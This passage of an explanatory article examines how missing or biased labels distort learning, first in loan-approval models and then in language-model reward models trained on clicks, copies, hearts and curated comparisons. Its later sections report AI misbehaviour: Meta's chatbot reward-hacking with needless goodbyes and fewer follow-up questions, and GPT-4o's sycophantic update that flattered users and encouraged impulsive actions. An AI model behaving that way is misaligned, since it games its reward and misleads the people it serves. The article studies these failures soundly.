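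The same researchers described a simpler version of the cycle a year earlier in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025). They began with a random sample of 6,000 to 60,000 people, depending on the dataset and model. In each round they drew more people at random, added only those the current model would approve, and retrained. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" model on the outcomes of everyone drawn.

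Recall, which in this study means the share of good borrowers whom the model approves, rose steadily. Precision rose slightly or stayed the same, and accuracy usually fell a little. The share of people in the data who received loans and defaulted rose. The oracle's results barely changed. A lender without an oracle would see recall and precision improve, and could blame the lower accuracy on a change in the market.

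Accuracy fell in this study and rose in the later one, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. As approved loans make up more of the file, measured accuracy moves towards the model's accuracy on the people it approves. In the example, the first model correctly predicts the outcome for 82.5% of the people it approves and 70% of those it refuses, so measured accuracy rises. If it were correct for 90% of those it refuses, measured accuracy would fall.

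All three datasets contain only people to whom a lender had already given credit, so even the oracle has no data on applicants the original lenders refused. The Lending Club results in the 2025 study also look too good. The model correctly predicted the outcome of 97% of loans in a dataset where half had defaulted, and some of its features may record events that happened after the loan was made.

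### Why a strict start is hard to undo

A lender can learn from its losses that it is too lenient, but it gets no similar warning when it is too strict, because it never sees the repayments that rejected applicants would have made.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a new bank that makes a profit if at least 70% of its borrowers repay. The bank knows applicants' FICO credit scores but not how those scores relate to repayment. It first lends only to applicants above a cutoff score, then trains a model on the results and uses the model to set its lending policy. When the starting cutoff was 650 or higher, the resulting decisions were essentially useless, and collecting more data under the same cutoff did not help. The strict policies did satisfy statistical parity.

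Retraining may never correct a model that is too strict. Many learning algorithms change a model's decisions only when it makes errors on the training data. If a strict lender's approved borrowers all repay as predicted, there are no errors, and the next model refuses everyone the last one refused. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender that starts out too strict and retrains in this way can't reach the best policy, even if that policy is a simple cutoff that the model could represent.

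To escape this problem, the lender must give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. The overlap condition is then a rule for making decisions as well as an assumption about old data. The chance can be small, and it doesn't have to be random, since approving every fiftieth applicant the lender would otherwise refuse would also work. The researchers also suggest always approving people whom the model expects to repay and leaving only the others to chance, so that nobody loses a loan to bad luck.

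### Approving more freely at first

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, objects that this approach leaves out the cost of exploration while the lender learns. His method counts the lender's gains and losses from the first applicant onwards. A repaid loan earns 1 − c and a default loses c, so the lender breaks even when a share c of its borrowers repay.

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best policy for a single type of applicant. If the lender has seen n outcomes and expects a share p to repay, the value of continuing to lend is

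p − c + γ × (expected value after one more outcome),

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes later profits count for less. The lender should approve the next applicant if this total is above zero. The last term can't be negative, because the lender can always stop. It can therefore be worth lending to people who are expected to lose money, if their outcomes might reveal a profitable group.

Suppose the break-even rate is 80%, and the lender thinks a new type of applicant repays either 90% or 60% of the time, with equal probability. The average is 75%, so each loan loses 0.05 units on average, and a lender that considers only the next loan would refuse. But 50 trial loans would almost certainly show which rate is right, for an expected loss of 2.5 units. If 950 more such people will apply, the lender has an even chance of earning about 0.1 units on each, which is worth about 47 units on average,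 far more than the trial costs.

If the lender had already seen 1,000 outcomes and 75% had repaid, another loan would teach it almost nothing. The best cutoff therefore starts below the break-even rate and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. The lender follows a separate policy of this kind for each type of applicant. When features have too many values to treat separately, Wei uses a model's predictions and the uncertainty of those predictions.

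Under this policy, a lender that stops approving a type of applicant never sees another outcome for it, so it never starts again. A few unlucky early defaults could permanently shut out a creditworthy group. Wei shows that if the lender instead cares about its average profit over an unlimited future, it should always give each type some chance of approval. The case for this is stronger if repayment rates change over time, which his model does not allow for.

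### Who bears the cost

These calculations include only the lender's money, but the loans also affect borrowers. Of the ten high-debt applicants approved by chance in the earlier example, three got loans they could repay and would otherwise have been refused. The other seven got a default on their record. Wei suggests that c could include this harm as well as the lender's losses, although the harm is harder to quantify. A lender could reduce it by offering smaller loans, but repaying a small loan doesn't show that someone would repay a large one.

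In other fields, decisions made to collect data can harm people who took no part in them. Kilbertus and colleagues call it unethical to release defendants by a coin flip. Courts can sometimes learn from differences between judges instead, as in the bail studies, so no one is released just to collect data.

Random decisions can also treat two people with the same features differently. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) warns that this might breach European non-discrimination law in some circumstances, and that exploration may be unjustifiable or illegal in criminal justice, employment and essential financial services. Customers may object too, since people differ in which random procedures they consider fair. Approving a few extra people avoids some of these problems, but an applicant who was refused may still ask why someone with the same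 features got a loan.

Lee and colleagues limit exploration to applicants in a band between clear approval and clear refusal. This avoids the riskiest loans, but the lender still learns nothing about anyone below the band, so if the model is badly wrong about those people, retraining won't correct it.

The simulation showed little benefit from exploring. Over ten quarters, the three policies that approved some uncertain applicants gave very similar results to one another and to ordinary retraining. When the recorded outcomes were biased, a different method did better on both profit and fairness. It includes the estimated gains and losses from refused loans when training the model, but collects no outcomes from refused applicants. These results don't settle whether exploration is useful, because it may need more than a narrow band of applicants and ten quarters to help.

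### Credit scores that cause defaults

More outcome data doesn't help if the model has changed the outcomes. A low credit score can make borrowing harder or more expensive, and the extra strain can push a person into a default that appears to confirm the score.

*Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) measured this effect using the way scores count inquiries, the checks lenders make when someone applies for credit. Several inquiries within 14 days count as one. Two people with otherwise similar credit reports can therefore have different scores because one applied a second time just before the 14 days ended and the other just after. Comparing these two groups separates the effect of the score from the effect of the borrower's circumstances.

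An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. The default rate didn't change among people with clean records, but it rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among those with earlier credit problems on their reports. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default in this group is self-fulfilling. The evidence comes from people whose inquiries were about two weeks apart, so it doesn't show what a fall of 50 points would do, or whether people who rarely apply for credit would respond the same way.

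They also show that the choice of accuracy measure affects whether a scoring company would want to prevent these defaults. Suppose 100 people have low scores and 100 have high scores, and each group defaults at its predicted rate.

| | Scores have no effect | Low scores cause 20 extra defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults among people with low scores | 30 | 50 |
| Defaults among people with high scores | 10 | 10 |
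| AUC (higher is better) | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The AUC improves because the extra defaults all occur among people with low scores, which separates defaulters more clearly from everyone else. A company that aims for a high AUC therefore has no reason to prevent them. The Brier score gets worse because an outcome with a 50% chance is harder to forecast than one with a 30% chance. But it doesn't get worse every time low scores cause more defaults. If they raised the risk from 50% to 90%, the Brier score would improve too.

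Random approval can't remove this effect, because people approved by chance still have credit scores, and those scores still affect their finances.

### When people respond to the model

Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they describe. Its central idea is a stable model, one that makes the best predictions for the population that results from its own use. Earlier work showed that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if

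ε × β / γ < 1,

where ε measures how strongly the population responds to changes in the model, β how much the training calculation responds to changes in the data, and γ (not Wei's discount factor) how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. Roughly, people must not react too strongly to each new model.

That result assumes the lender sees every outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on approved applicants alone can end up as far from the stable model as possible, even if nobody reacts to the model. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay. We can think of 10% of applicants as existing customers and the other 90% as new ones. The model has a single weight w, which can't be negative. Existing customers score w, new ones score −w, and the lender approves anyone with a score of at least zero.

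If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, retraining would set w to zero and everyone would get a loan. But if w starts even slightly above zero, the lender approves only existing customers. They all repay, so the model fits their outcomes better as w grows. Retraining therefore pushes w to its maximum, and new customers never get a loan. The example depends on a model too simple to represent that everyone repays, but it shows that stability in the lender's own data may mean very little.

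Valdrighi and colleagues propose training a model on the recorded outcomes of approved applicants and a near-worst-case loss for refused ones. To limit how bad that case can be, they assume that the chance of repayment changes gradually with a person's features. For example, if the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of credit score, and approved applicants at one score repay half the time, then refused applicants one unit lower would repay between 35% and 65% of the time.

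The method was tested in a simulation of 400 lending rounds, each with 100,000 applicants, where loans changed people's later credit scores. The average range for refused applicants narrowed from 100 percentage points to about 8. The method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome visible, and ended closer to the stable model than training only on approved loans did. Adding approved loans from earlier rounds did little to help the usual approach, because they came from similar applicants.

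The limit of 15 points can't be learned from approved loans alone, so the researchers gave the method the correct value in the main tests. Performance hardly changed when they set the limit up to 50% too high or too low. They also tried estimating the limit from a small group of randomly accepted applicants, so even this method may need some random approval.

Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a stable model can still be a bad one. In the credit score example, a forecast that 50% of people with low scores will default is stable, because half of them do default once lenders use the scores. Retraining would keep confirming the forecast and never reveal that only 30% would have defaulted if lenders had not used the scores. To discover that, someone would have to change the scores of otherwise similar people, as the 14-day rule does by accident, and compare what happens.

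## Reward models trained on clicks and copied answers

A company that trains a language model on its users' behaviour often can't tell which outcomes are missing, whereas a lender that retrains on its own decisions at least knows whom it refused.

This behaviour usually enters training through a reward model, which learns from feedback to score a language model's answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a process in which the language model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and a training step makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. They also combine several reward signals, and the weight on each shapes how the finished model behaves. If a reward model overrates some kind of answer,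 the language model learns to give that kind more often.

Feedback is explicit when someone rates an answer or chooses between two. This takes effort because the person has to stop and judge. Implicit feedback, such as a click, a copied answer or a shared link, takes almost no extra effort because users produce it anyway.

### Uncopied answers

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes copying with the same formula as for loans, Y = Z × Y*. Here Y* is 1 if the user finds the answer good, Z is 1 if the user is disposed to copy good answers, and Y is 1 if the user copies it. A lender's file has a column for Z but the chat log doesn't, so an uncopied answer may be bad, or it may be good but shown to a user who wasn't disposed to copy it.

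Suppose 70% of answers are good, both to factual questions and in open chat. Users copy 60% of the good factual answers for use in documents, and 5% of the good chat answers.

| | Factual questions | Open chat |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Good and copied | 420 | 35 |
| Good but not copied | 280 | 665 |
| Bad | 300 | 300 |
| Copy rate | 42% | 3.5% |

A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as bad will predict a 42% chance that a factual answer is good and a 3.5% chance that a chat answer is good. Of the 965 chat answers it treats as bad, 69% are actually good.

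Copy rates alone can't correct this, because each one is a product:

copy rate = share of answers that are good × share of good answers that users copy.

The chat rate of 3.5% could be 70% × 5%, 35% × 10%, or 3.5% × 100%, so the share of good chat answers could be anything from 3.5% to 100%. The share of good factual answers could be anything from 42% to 100%. The company can't tell which kind is good more often, and collecting more conversations wouldn't help.

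A record of Z would resolve the problem here, assuming that the labels are missing at random. The company would know which 50 of the 1,000 chat users were disposed to copy, and would see that 35 of them (70%) did.

The harm from this error depends on how training uses the scores. Common methods compare several answers to the same prompt, so marking down all chat answers equally may change little. The error matters more when satisfied users copy some answers to a prompt more often than others. Suppose users ask for help with a difficult letter. Advice on what to say would satisfy 80% of them, and 10% of those satisfied would copy it. A finished draft would satisfy only 50%, but 60% of those would copy it. Overall, 8% of users would copy the advice and 30% would copy the draft, so training would push the language model towards drafts.

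### Assumptions about who copies

Machine learning researchers call such data positive and unlabelled. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that an unlabelled case is either a true negative or a positive that nobody labelled, so learning requires assumptions about how the labels arose, how the classes are distributed, or both.

According to *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), the most common assumption is that the labelled positives are a random subsample of all positives. In the example, this would mean that users copy good answers at the same rate in chat and for factual questions. If the company also knows that 70% of all answers are good, it can work out that rate. Users copied 455 of the 2,000 answers, or 22.75%, so they must have copied 32.5% of the good ones. Dividing each setting's copy rate by 32.5% puts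 the share of good answers at 11% in chat and 129% for factual questions.

A result of 129% is impossible, so the assumption is false. The error would be harder to notice if users copied only 10% of good factual answers, because the same calculation would then give plausible but wrong figures of 93% for factual questions and 47% for chat.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, argue that most data of this kind have selection biases, for example because the labelled cases are more obviously positive. In their experiments, allowing for selection bias improved the classifiers even when the selection method was unknown.

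### Four hidden groups

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, tries to jointly estimate answer quality and users' willingness to copy. It divides answers into four groups. The last column gives each group's true share in the chat example, assuming that the 5% of users willing to copy receive good answers as often as everyone else.

| Group | Is the answer good? | Is the user disposed to copy? | Copied? | Share of chat answers |
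|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.5% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No | 1.5% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No | 66.5% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No | 28.5% |

A copied answer must belong to the first group. For an uncopied one, the method estimates the probability of each of the other three. It alternates between two steps:

1. One small network estimates the chance that an answer is good, and another estimates the chance that the user would act on a good one. From these two numbers, the method calculates the group probabilities.
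2. It holds the group probabilities fixed and trains both networks to match them. An uncopied answer with a 69% chance of being good counts as 0.69 of a good answer and 0.31 of a bad one.

The fractional labels resemble those in fuzzy augmentation, which gave a lender no new information about its rejected applicants. Here, the copied answers do constrain the result, but only through the product of the two estimates.

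Running the alternation on the chat example with a single number in place of each network shows the effect. If both estimates start at 50%, an uncopied answer has a one-in-three chance of being good, so the new estimate of quality is 3.5% + 96.5%/3, or about 36%. Further rounds lower it to 18.7%, where it stays, but other starting points lead to different final values.

| Starting estimates (good / would copy) | Final estimates (good / would copy) |
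|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 18.7% / 18.7% |
| 90% / 10% | 89.3% / 3.9% |
| 10% / 90% | 3.9% / 89.3% |

Each pair of final estimates predicts a copy rate of 3.5%, so the data can't be used to choose between them. The true values, 70% and 5%, fit equally well, but the alternation reaches them only from certain starting points.

Real networks take the text of each answer as input, which can help separate quality from willingness to copy if some features affect only quality and others affect only willingness. Even then, halving every estimate of quality and doubling every estimate of willingness would leave the predicted copy rates unchanged, as long as no doubled estimate exceeds 100%. Choosing between such solutions requires restricting the form of the networks or knowing something about quality from another source.

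Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective they would use if they could see every user's true preference. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct. In the chat example, that means knowing that an uncopied answer has a 69% chance of being good, which is equivalent to knowing that 70% of all chat answers are good. The proof does not show that the alternation will find the correct probabilities.

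### Tests with simulated copying

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets in which every answer has a rating. HelpSteer has about 37,000 answers scored for helpfulness, UltraFeedback has GPT-4's scores for answers to about 64,000 prompts, and PKU-SafeRLHF has more than 30,000 dialogues graded by the severity of potential harm. They turned the ratings into good and bad labels and hid some of the good labels in the training data, but left the test labels unchanged.

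The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions account for. The best competing method differs between datasets.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat unlabelled answers as bad | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best rival method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, by 0.03 to 0.05, but another method had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

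The derivation assumes that, for a given answer, users who are disposed to act are as likely to like it as users who aren't. This could easily be false. Suppose half of the people who receive an answer are drafting a document and would copy it if they liked it, while the other half are browsing. If 50% of the drafters and 90% of the browsers like it, then 70% of all users like it. But only 25% copy it, and dividing that by the 50% who are disposed to copy gives an estimate of 50%.

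The simulation also breaks the assumption, at least formally. It first set the chance that users act at 100% for a good answer and 50% for a bad one, then hid or revealed good labels at random to reach a chosen share. The 50% doesn't affect the training data, because a bad answer stays unlabelled whether or not the user acts on it.

A more serious mismatch is that every good answer in the tests had the same chance of keeping its label. Wang and colleagues consider such uniform selection unrealistic, and many of the rival methods assume it. The tests therefore leave out the difference between factual questions and chat that motivated the method. R² fell when the researchers froze the network that estimates willingness to act, and they concluded that willingness varies between answers. But a frozen network keeps its initial estimates, so the fall may only show that those estimates were wrong.

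Hiding good labels at the same rate for every answer also makes the naive model look worse than it would be in use. If 30% of good labels remain visible, the naive model's best prediction for each answer is 30% of the true probability. This greatly lowers R² but doesn't change the ranking of the answers, which is mostly what training relies on.

The results from training language models are more persuasive on this point. Wang and colleagues used several of the reward models to train Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and had another language model judge its responses to harmful requests. On the HarmBench safety test, Qwen2.5 scored 0.838 when trained with the naive reward model, 0.906 with the best competing method and 0.926 with ImplicitRM. So the correction probably improved the ranking as well as the scale, although labels were still missing from the reward model's training data in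 an unrealistically simple way.

The method also treats every copied answer as good. Wang and colleagues name mistaken clicks as an exception. People also sometimes copy a bad answer to complain about it.

### Adding a few clean labels

A separate check on quality can estimate the share of good answers, which copy rates alone can't. Suppose experts review a random 100 of the chat answers and find 70 good ones. The estimated share is then 70%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Dividing the 3.5% copy rate by 70% shows that users copy about 5% of good chat answers. Random audits help an AI company in roughly the same way that approving some applicants at random helps a lender.

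Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on ImplicitRM, present a method for such labels in *CleanRM*. They describe feedback by two error rates, which can differ from answer to answer. A good answer gets negative feedback with probability μ, and a bad answer gets positive feedback with probability ν. In the copying example, counting uncopied answers as negative makes μ 40% for factual questions and 95% for chat, while ν is zero. Pan and colleagues note that these rates generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone.

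CleanRM first trains a network to estimate the two rates for each answer, then uses them to correct the recorded feedback r (1 for positive, 0 for negative):

corrected label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

For chat, a copied answer gets a corrected label of 1/0.05 = 20 and an uncopied one gets 0. These values make no sense as individual labels, but their average is 3.5% × 20 = 70%, which is correct. The method compares the corrected labels with the clean ones using optimal transport, which pairs up two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch between two points is larger if their labels differ or their answers have different content. The network adjusts its error rates to minimize the total mismatch, and the reward model then trains on a loss corrected with the same rates.

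The corrected loss is unbiased if the error rates are correct and add up to less than one. This condition resembles ImplicitRM's, but the clean labels provide separate evidence about whether it holds. To meet the overlap condition, the clean labels have to cover the same kinds of answers as the feedback, with both good and bad examples similar to each kind. If the experts check only factual answers, the quality of chat answers stays unknown.

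In the main tests, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with a probability that varied from answer to answer. They used the same three datasets as Wang and colleagues and again measured R² on clean test labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the noisy labels as they are | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Best method without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
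| Best earlier method with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

A negative R² means the model did worse than predicting the average for everyone. The best earlier method with clean labels was barely ahead of the best one without them, so the benefit of clean labels depends on how a method uses them. With a single error rate for all answers, CleanRM's R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. Allowing the error rate to vary clearly mattered in these data, where the rate did vary.

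The two sets of results aren't comparable because the researchers damaged the labels in different ways, and Pan and colleagues didn't compare their method with ImplicitRM. When they varied the amount of noise, they also tested flip rates only up to 20%. Copying can hide far more than that (95% of good chat answers in the example), and the correction then depends on a few answers with very large weights.

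Someone also has to decide what counts as a clean label. An expert can check whether a factual answer is correct, but may be a poor judge of whether a lonely user enjoyed a conversation.

### Love reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's training on sparse feedback from a real product. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, labelling every message without one as 0, like the naive model above. They raised the share of positive examples to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from.

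The reward model predicted reactions well, with an AUC of 0.85 on later conversations. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of Love reactions. The log shows whether each message received a reaction, so missing labels don't affect these figures. But they measure how accurately the model predicts Y, the reaction, and Meta wanted to know about Y*, whether users were satisfied.

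The evidence linking hearts to retention is a correlation. New users who gave hearts to a share of their first-day messages that was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. Han and colleagues controlled for how much people used the chatbot that first day, but cheerful people may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back. The correlation is also weak evidence of how satisfied people were with the messages they didn't react to.

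The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted Love reactions. The other two reward models, for helpfulness and safety, were trained on expert annotators' judgements. Each version answered at least a million live prompts.

| | No weight | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
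| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight (95% interval from under 1% to nearly 19%) and by 28% with the high weight, which amounts to 280 extra love reactions per million prompts. More than 998,000 of every million prompts still led to no reaction, and the experiment can't show whether the people who sent them were more or less satisfied.

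Some of these changes reflect who responds and when. Love reactions cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and the largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. People asking for a recipe or a line of code may have been just as satisfied without sending a heart, but the training changed the chatbot for them too.

The farewells probably arose because users often send a heart as they end a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so saying goodbye may raise the chance of a reaction without improving the answer. The version with the high weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users whose messages were unclear. Both versions trained on reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues call the unnecessary farewells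 reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward.

The chatbot also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, which fits the finding that people give hearts to warm, encouraging messages. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for tone and style. It sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot declines a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety model to limit the damage.

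Correcting for missing reactions would be difficult when reactions are this rare. If 70% of messages were good and only good ones got hearts, one good message in 700 would receive a heart. A correction like CleanRM's would have to weight each heart by about 700, and by even more in settings where people react least.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows that feedback can be misleading even when users can express disapproval. On April 25, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

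One of the changes was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably increased the sycophancy further because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

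A thumbs-down is an explicit negative label, unlike an uncopied answer. The ratings could still be unrepresentative, but OpenAI gave no figures in its two statements about the update for how many people rated answers or how they differed from other users. It did describe a problem with what raters reward. If most users enjoy flattery in the moment, collecting a rating from every user would not remove the bias.

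The company's tests give this explanation some support. Before the launch, it tried the update on a small number of users and looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users seemed to like it. Usage patterns also cover people who never rate anything, so the favourable result may not have come only from an unusual group of raters. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

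ImplicitRM couldn't correct this kind of error, because it treats every positive reaction as a sign of a good answer. CleanRM could in principle. Suppose 40 of 100 flattering answers are good, and users approve of all 40 and half of the other 60. The approval rate is 70%, μ is zero and ν is 50%, so the corrected share is (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50 = 40%. But the clean labels would have to come from people who aren't swayed by the flattery. If they enjoy it as much as the users do, they will also approve of 70 answers, and the method will correct nothing.

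OpenAI had a little evidence of this kind before the launch. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. It has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when user test results look good.

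## Reward models trained on curated comparisons

Developers can pay people to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Each rated pair has an explicit winner, so developers don't have to infer preferences from clicks. But they often discard many of these pairs before training or testing a reward model, and its measured accuracy then describes only the pairs they kept.

### Training on pairs of answers

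The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model. As Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, it gives every answer a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If the rater chose A, the penalty is −ln(0.73) = 0.31. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.31, and the gradient on the scores is nearly three times as large.

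Only the gap between two scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. A high score therefore means only that an answer should be preferred to answers with lower scores, not that it is good.

Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers to long ones. If the training data include everyone's votes, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, which gives the short answer a 60% chance of winning.

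A reward model's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer raters chose. Random guessing gets 50%.

### The filters

Someone has to generate the answers before a pair can enter the training or test set. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 13 language models for the text questions in its benchmark, which also covers images, video and audio. If none of the 13 asked the user a clarifying question, no rater could have preferred a response that did.

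Developers also choose the raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, whose creators removed more than 350 annotators for failing several quality or performance checks. Some had pasted in their feedback or seemed to have used AI to write it. Others had repeatedly given feedback that the auditors considered poor, which is a more subjective reason for removal.

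Curators may then drop pairs that divide the raters. The public release of HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers from NVIDIA, left out pairs with high disagreement. It has about 10,000 pairs, compared with 12,000 in the fuller version that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied in *Diverging Preferences*.

Low confidence is another reason to drop a pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discarded pairs when an annotator couldn't tell which answer was better. In some of the ambiguous pairs it describes, both answers asked the user to clarify a vague question and differed only in wording.

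Ties can make a large difference to measured accuracy. Jin and colleagues' reward model is correct on 73.7% of pairs with ties excluded and 65.4% with ties included. Part of that gap arises because including ties gives the model three possible answers instead of two.

Dropping pairs that annotators disagree on also changes what a reward model learns from the remaining pairs. Suppose a curator has 1,000 pairs of short and long answers, asks three people about each, and keeps only the pairs with unanimous verdicts. If 60% of people prefer short answers, about 216 pairs will be unanimous for the short answer and 64 for the long one. Short answers then win 77% of the remaining pairs, and the best-fitting reward gap between short and long answers is 1.22, three times the true value. The labels are missing not at random, because the votes determine which pairs are kept.

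### When there is no right answer

Suppose a curator starts with 1,000 pairs, drops 300 because raters disagreed, and reports that the model is 90% accurate on the other 700, or right on 630 of them. If every dropped pair has a right answer, the model's accuracy across all 1,000 is between 63% and 93%, depending on how many of the dropped pairs it gets right. The calculation is the same as for refused loans.

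Some dropped pairs have a right answer. Raters might disagree about two summaries of a medical study because only some of them noticed an error in one. The correct label is then missing from the data, just as a lender's data doesn't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

One divisive pair in *Diverging Preferences* consists of two answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. If some people like detail and others want a quick reply, there may be no fact about which answer is better for everyone.

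Suppose that 100 of the 300 dropped pairs have a right answer and 200 don't. The model's accuracy on the 800 pairs with a right answer is then between 79% and 91%, depending on how many of those 100 it gets right. For the other 200, the developer could instead test whether the model predicts the share of people who prefer each answer, because when opinion splits 60–40, even a perfect model can match a randomly chosen rater only 60% of the time.

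Reject inference could help with the 100 pairs. A careful fact-checker might find the error in the medical summary, much as a credit bureau might know how a refused applicant handled another loan. The necklace pair has no correct winner, so no later evidence could show whether a chosen label was right. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) points out that methods which treat disagreement as noise assume that every item has a single objective label.

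Curators don't know how many dropped pairs are of each kind, and a pair can be both. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One answer might be the most accurate, another might refer the user to a doctor, and a third might do the most to calm their fears. Raters can agree on every medical fact and still choose different answers because they rank those aims differently.

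### Evidence for filtering

The experiments in *Skywork-Reward-V2* provide good evidence for filtering. The researchers collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data using search engines, code and other tools. Two reward models from this stage, along with language models acting as judges, were then used to sort the rest. Where the filter contradicted a pair's original label, the researchers could flip the label, making the losing answer the winner.

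They then asked people to judge samples of the kept and flipped pairs. For comparison, they also tried filtering with two older reward models.

| Reward models used for filtering | People agreed with the kept labels | People agreed with the flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models | 71% | 60% |
| Two models from the first stage | 86% | 92% |

In most of the flipped pairs, therefore, one answer was better but the original label favored the other. Flipping resembles reject inference, except that here people checked a sample of the results. Adding flipped pairs to the training data raised the best model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million uncurated pairs had brought almost no improvement.

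Human guidance accounted for much of the difference. In that earlier experiment, reward models averaged 83.0 after eight rounds of curation with human guidance, compared with 74.5 when language models and a reward model did the filtering and flipping alone.

These results provide little evidence about pairs without a right answer. The human check covered kept and flipped pairs, but not those that annotators had found impossible to decide. The annotators also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues note that the benchmarks, too, consist largely of pairs with a clear winner, and suggest that this may partly explain their gains. A model trained mostly on clear cases should do best on a test of clear cases.

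Keeping every disagreement also has a drawback. When the researchers mixed pairs with opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn irrelevant patterns such as text formatting.

A smaller study shows more directly what a filter discards. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) instructed AI agents to behave better or worse, for example by being warm or cold to a customer, and labelled the agent with the better instructions as the winner. Three human raters judged each of 150 pairs, and the majority agreed with 73% of the labels. Two language models then screened out any pair whose label they disagreed with. Among the 104 pairs that remained (69%), the human majority agreed with 85% of the labels.

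These percentages imply that 88 of the 104 kept labels and 22 of the 46 discarded ones were right. The discarded labels were about as reliable as a coin toss, so removing them made the data cleaner, but it also removed correct labels. Raters were barely more confident about the kept pairs, so the filter doesn't seem to have simply kept the easy ones.

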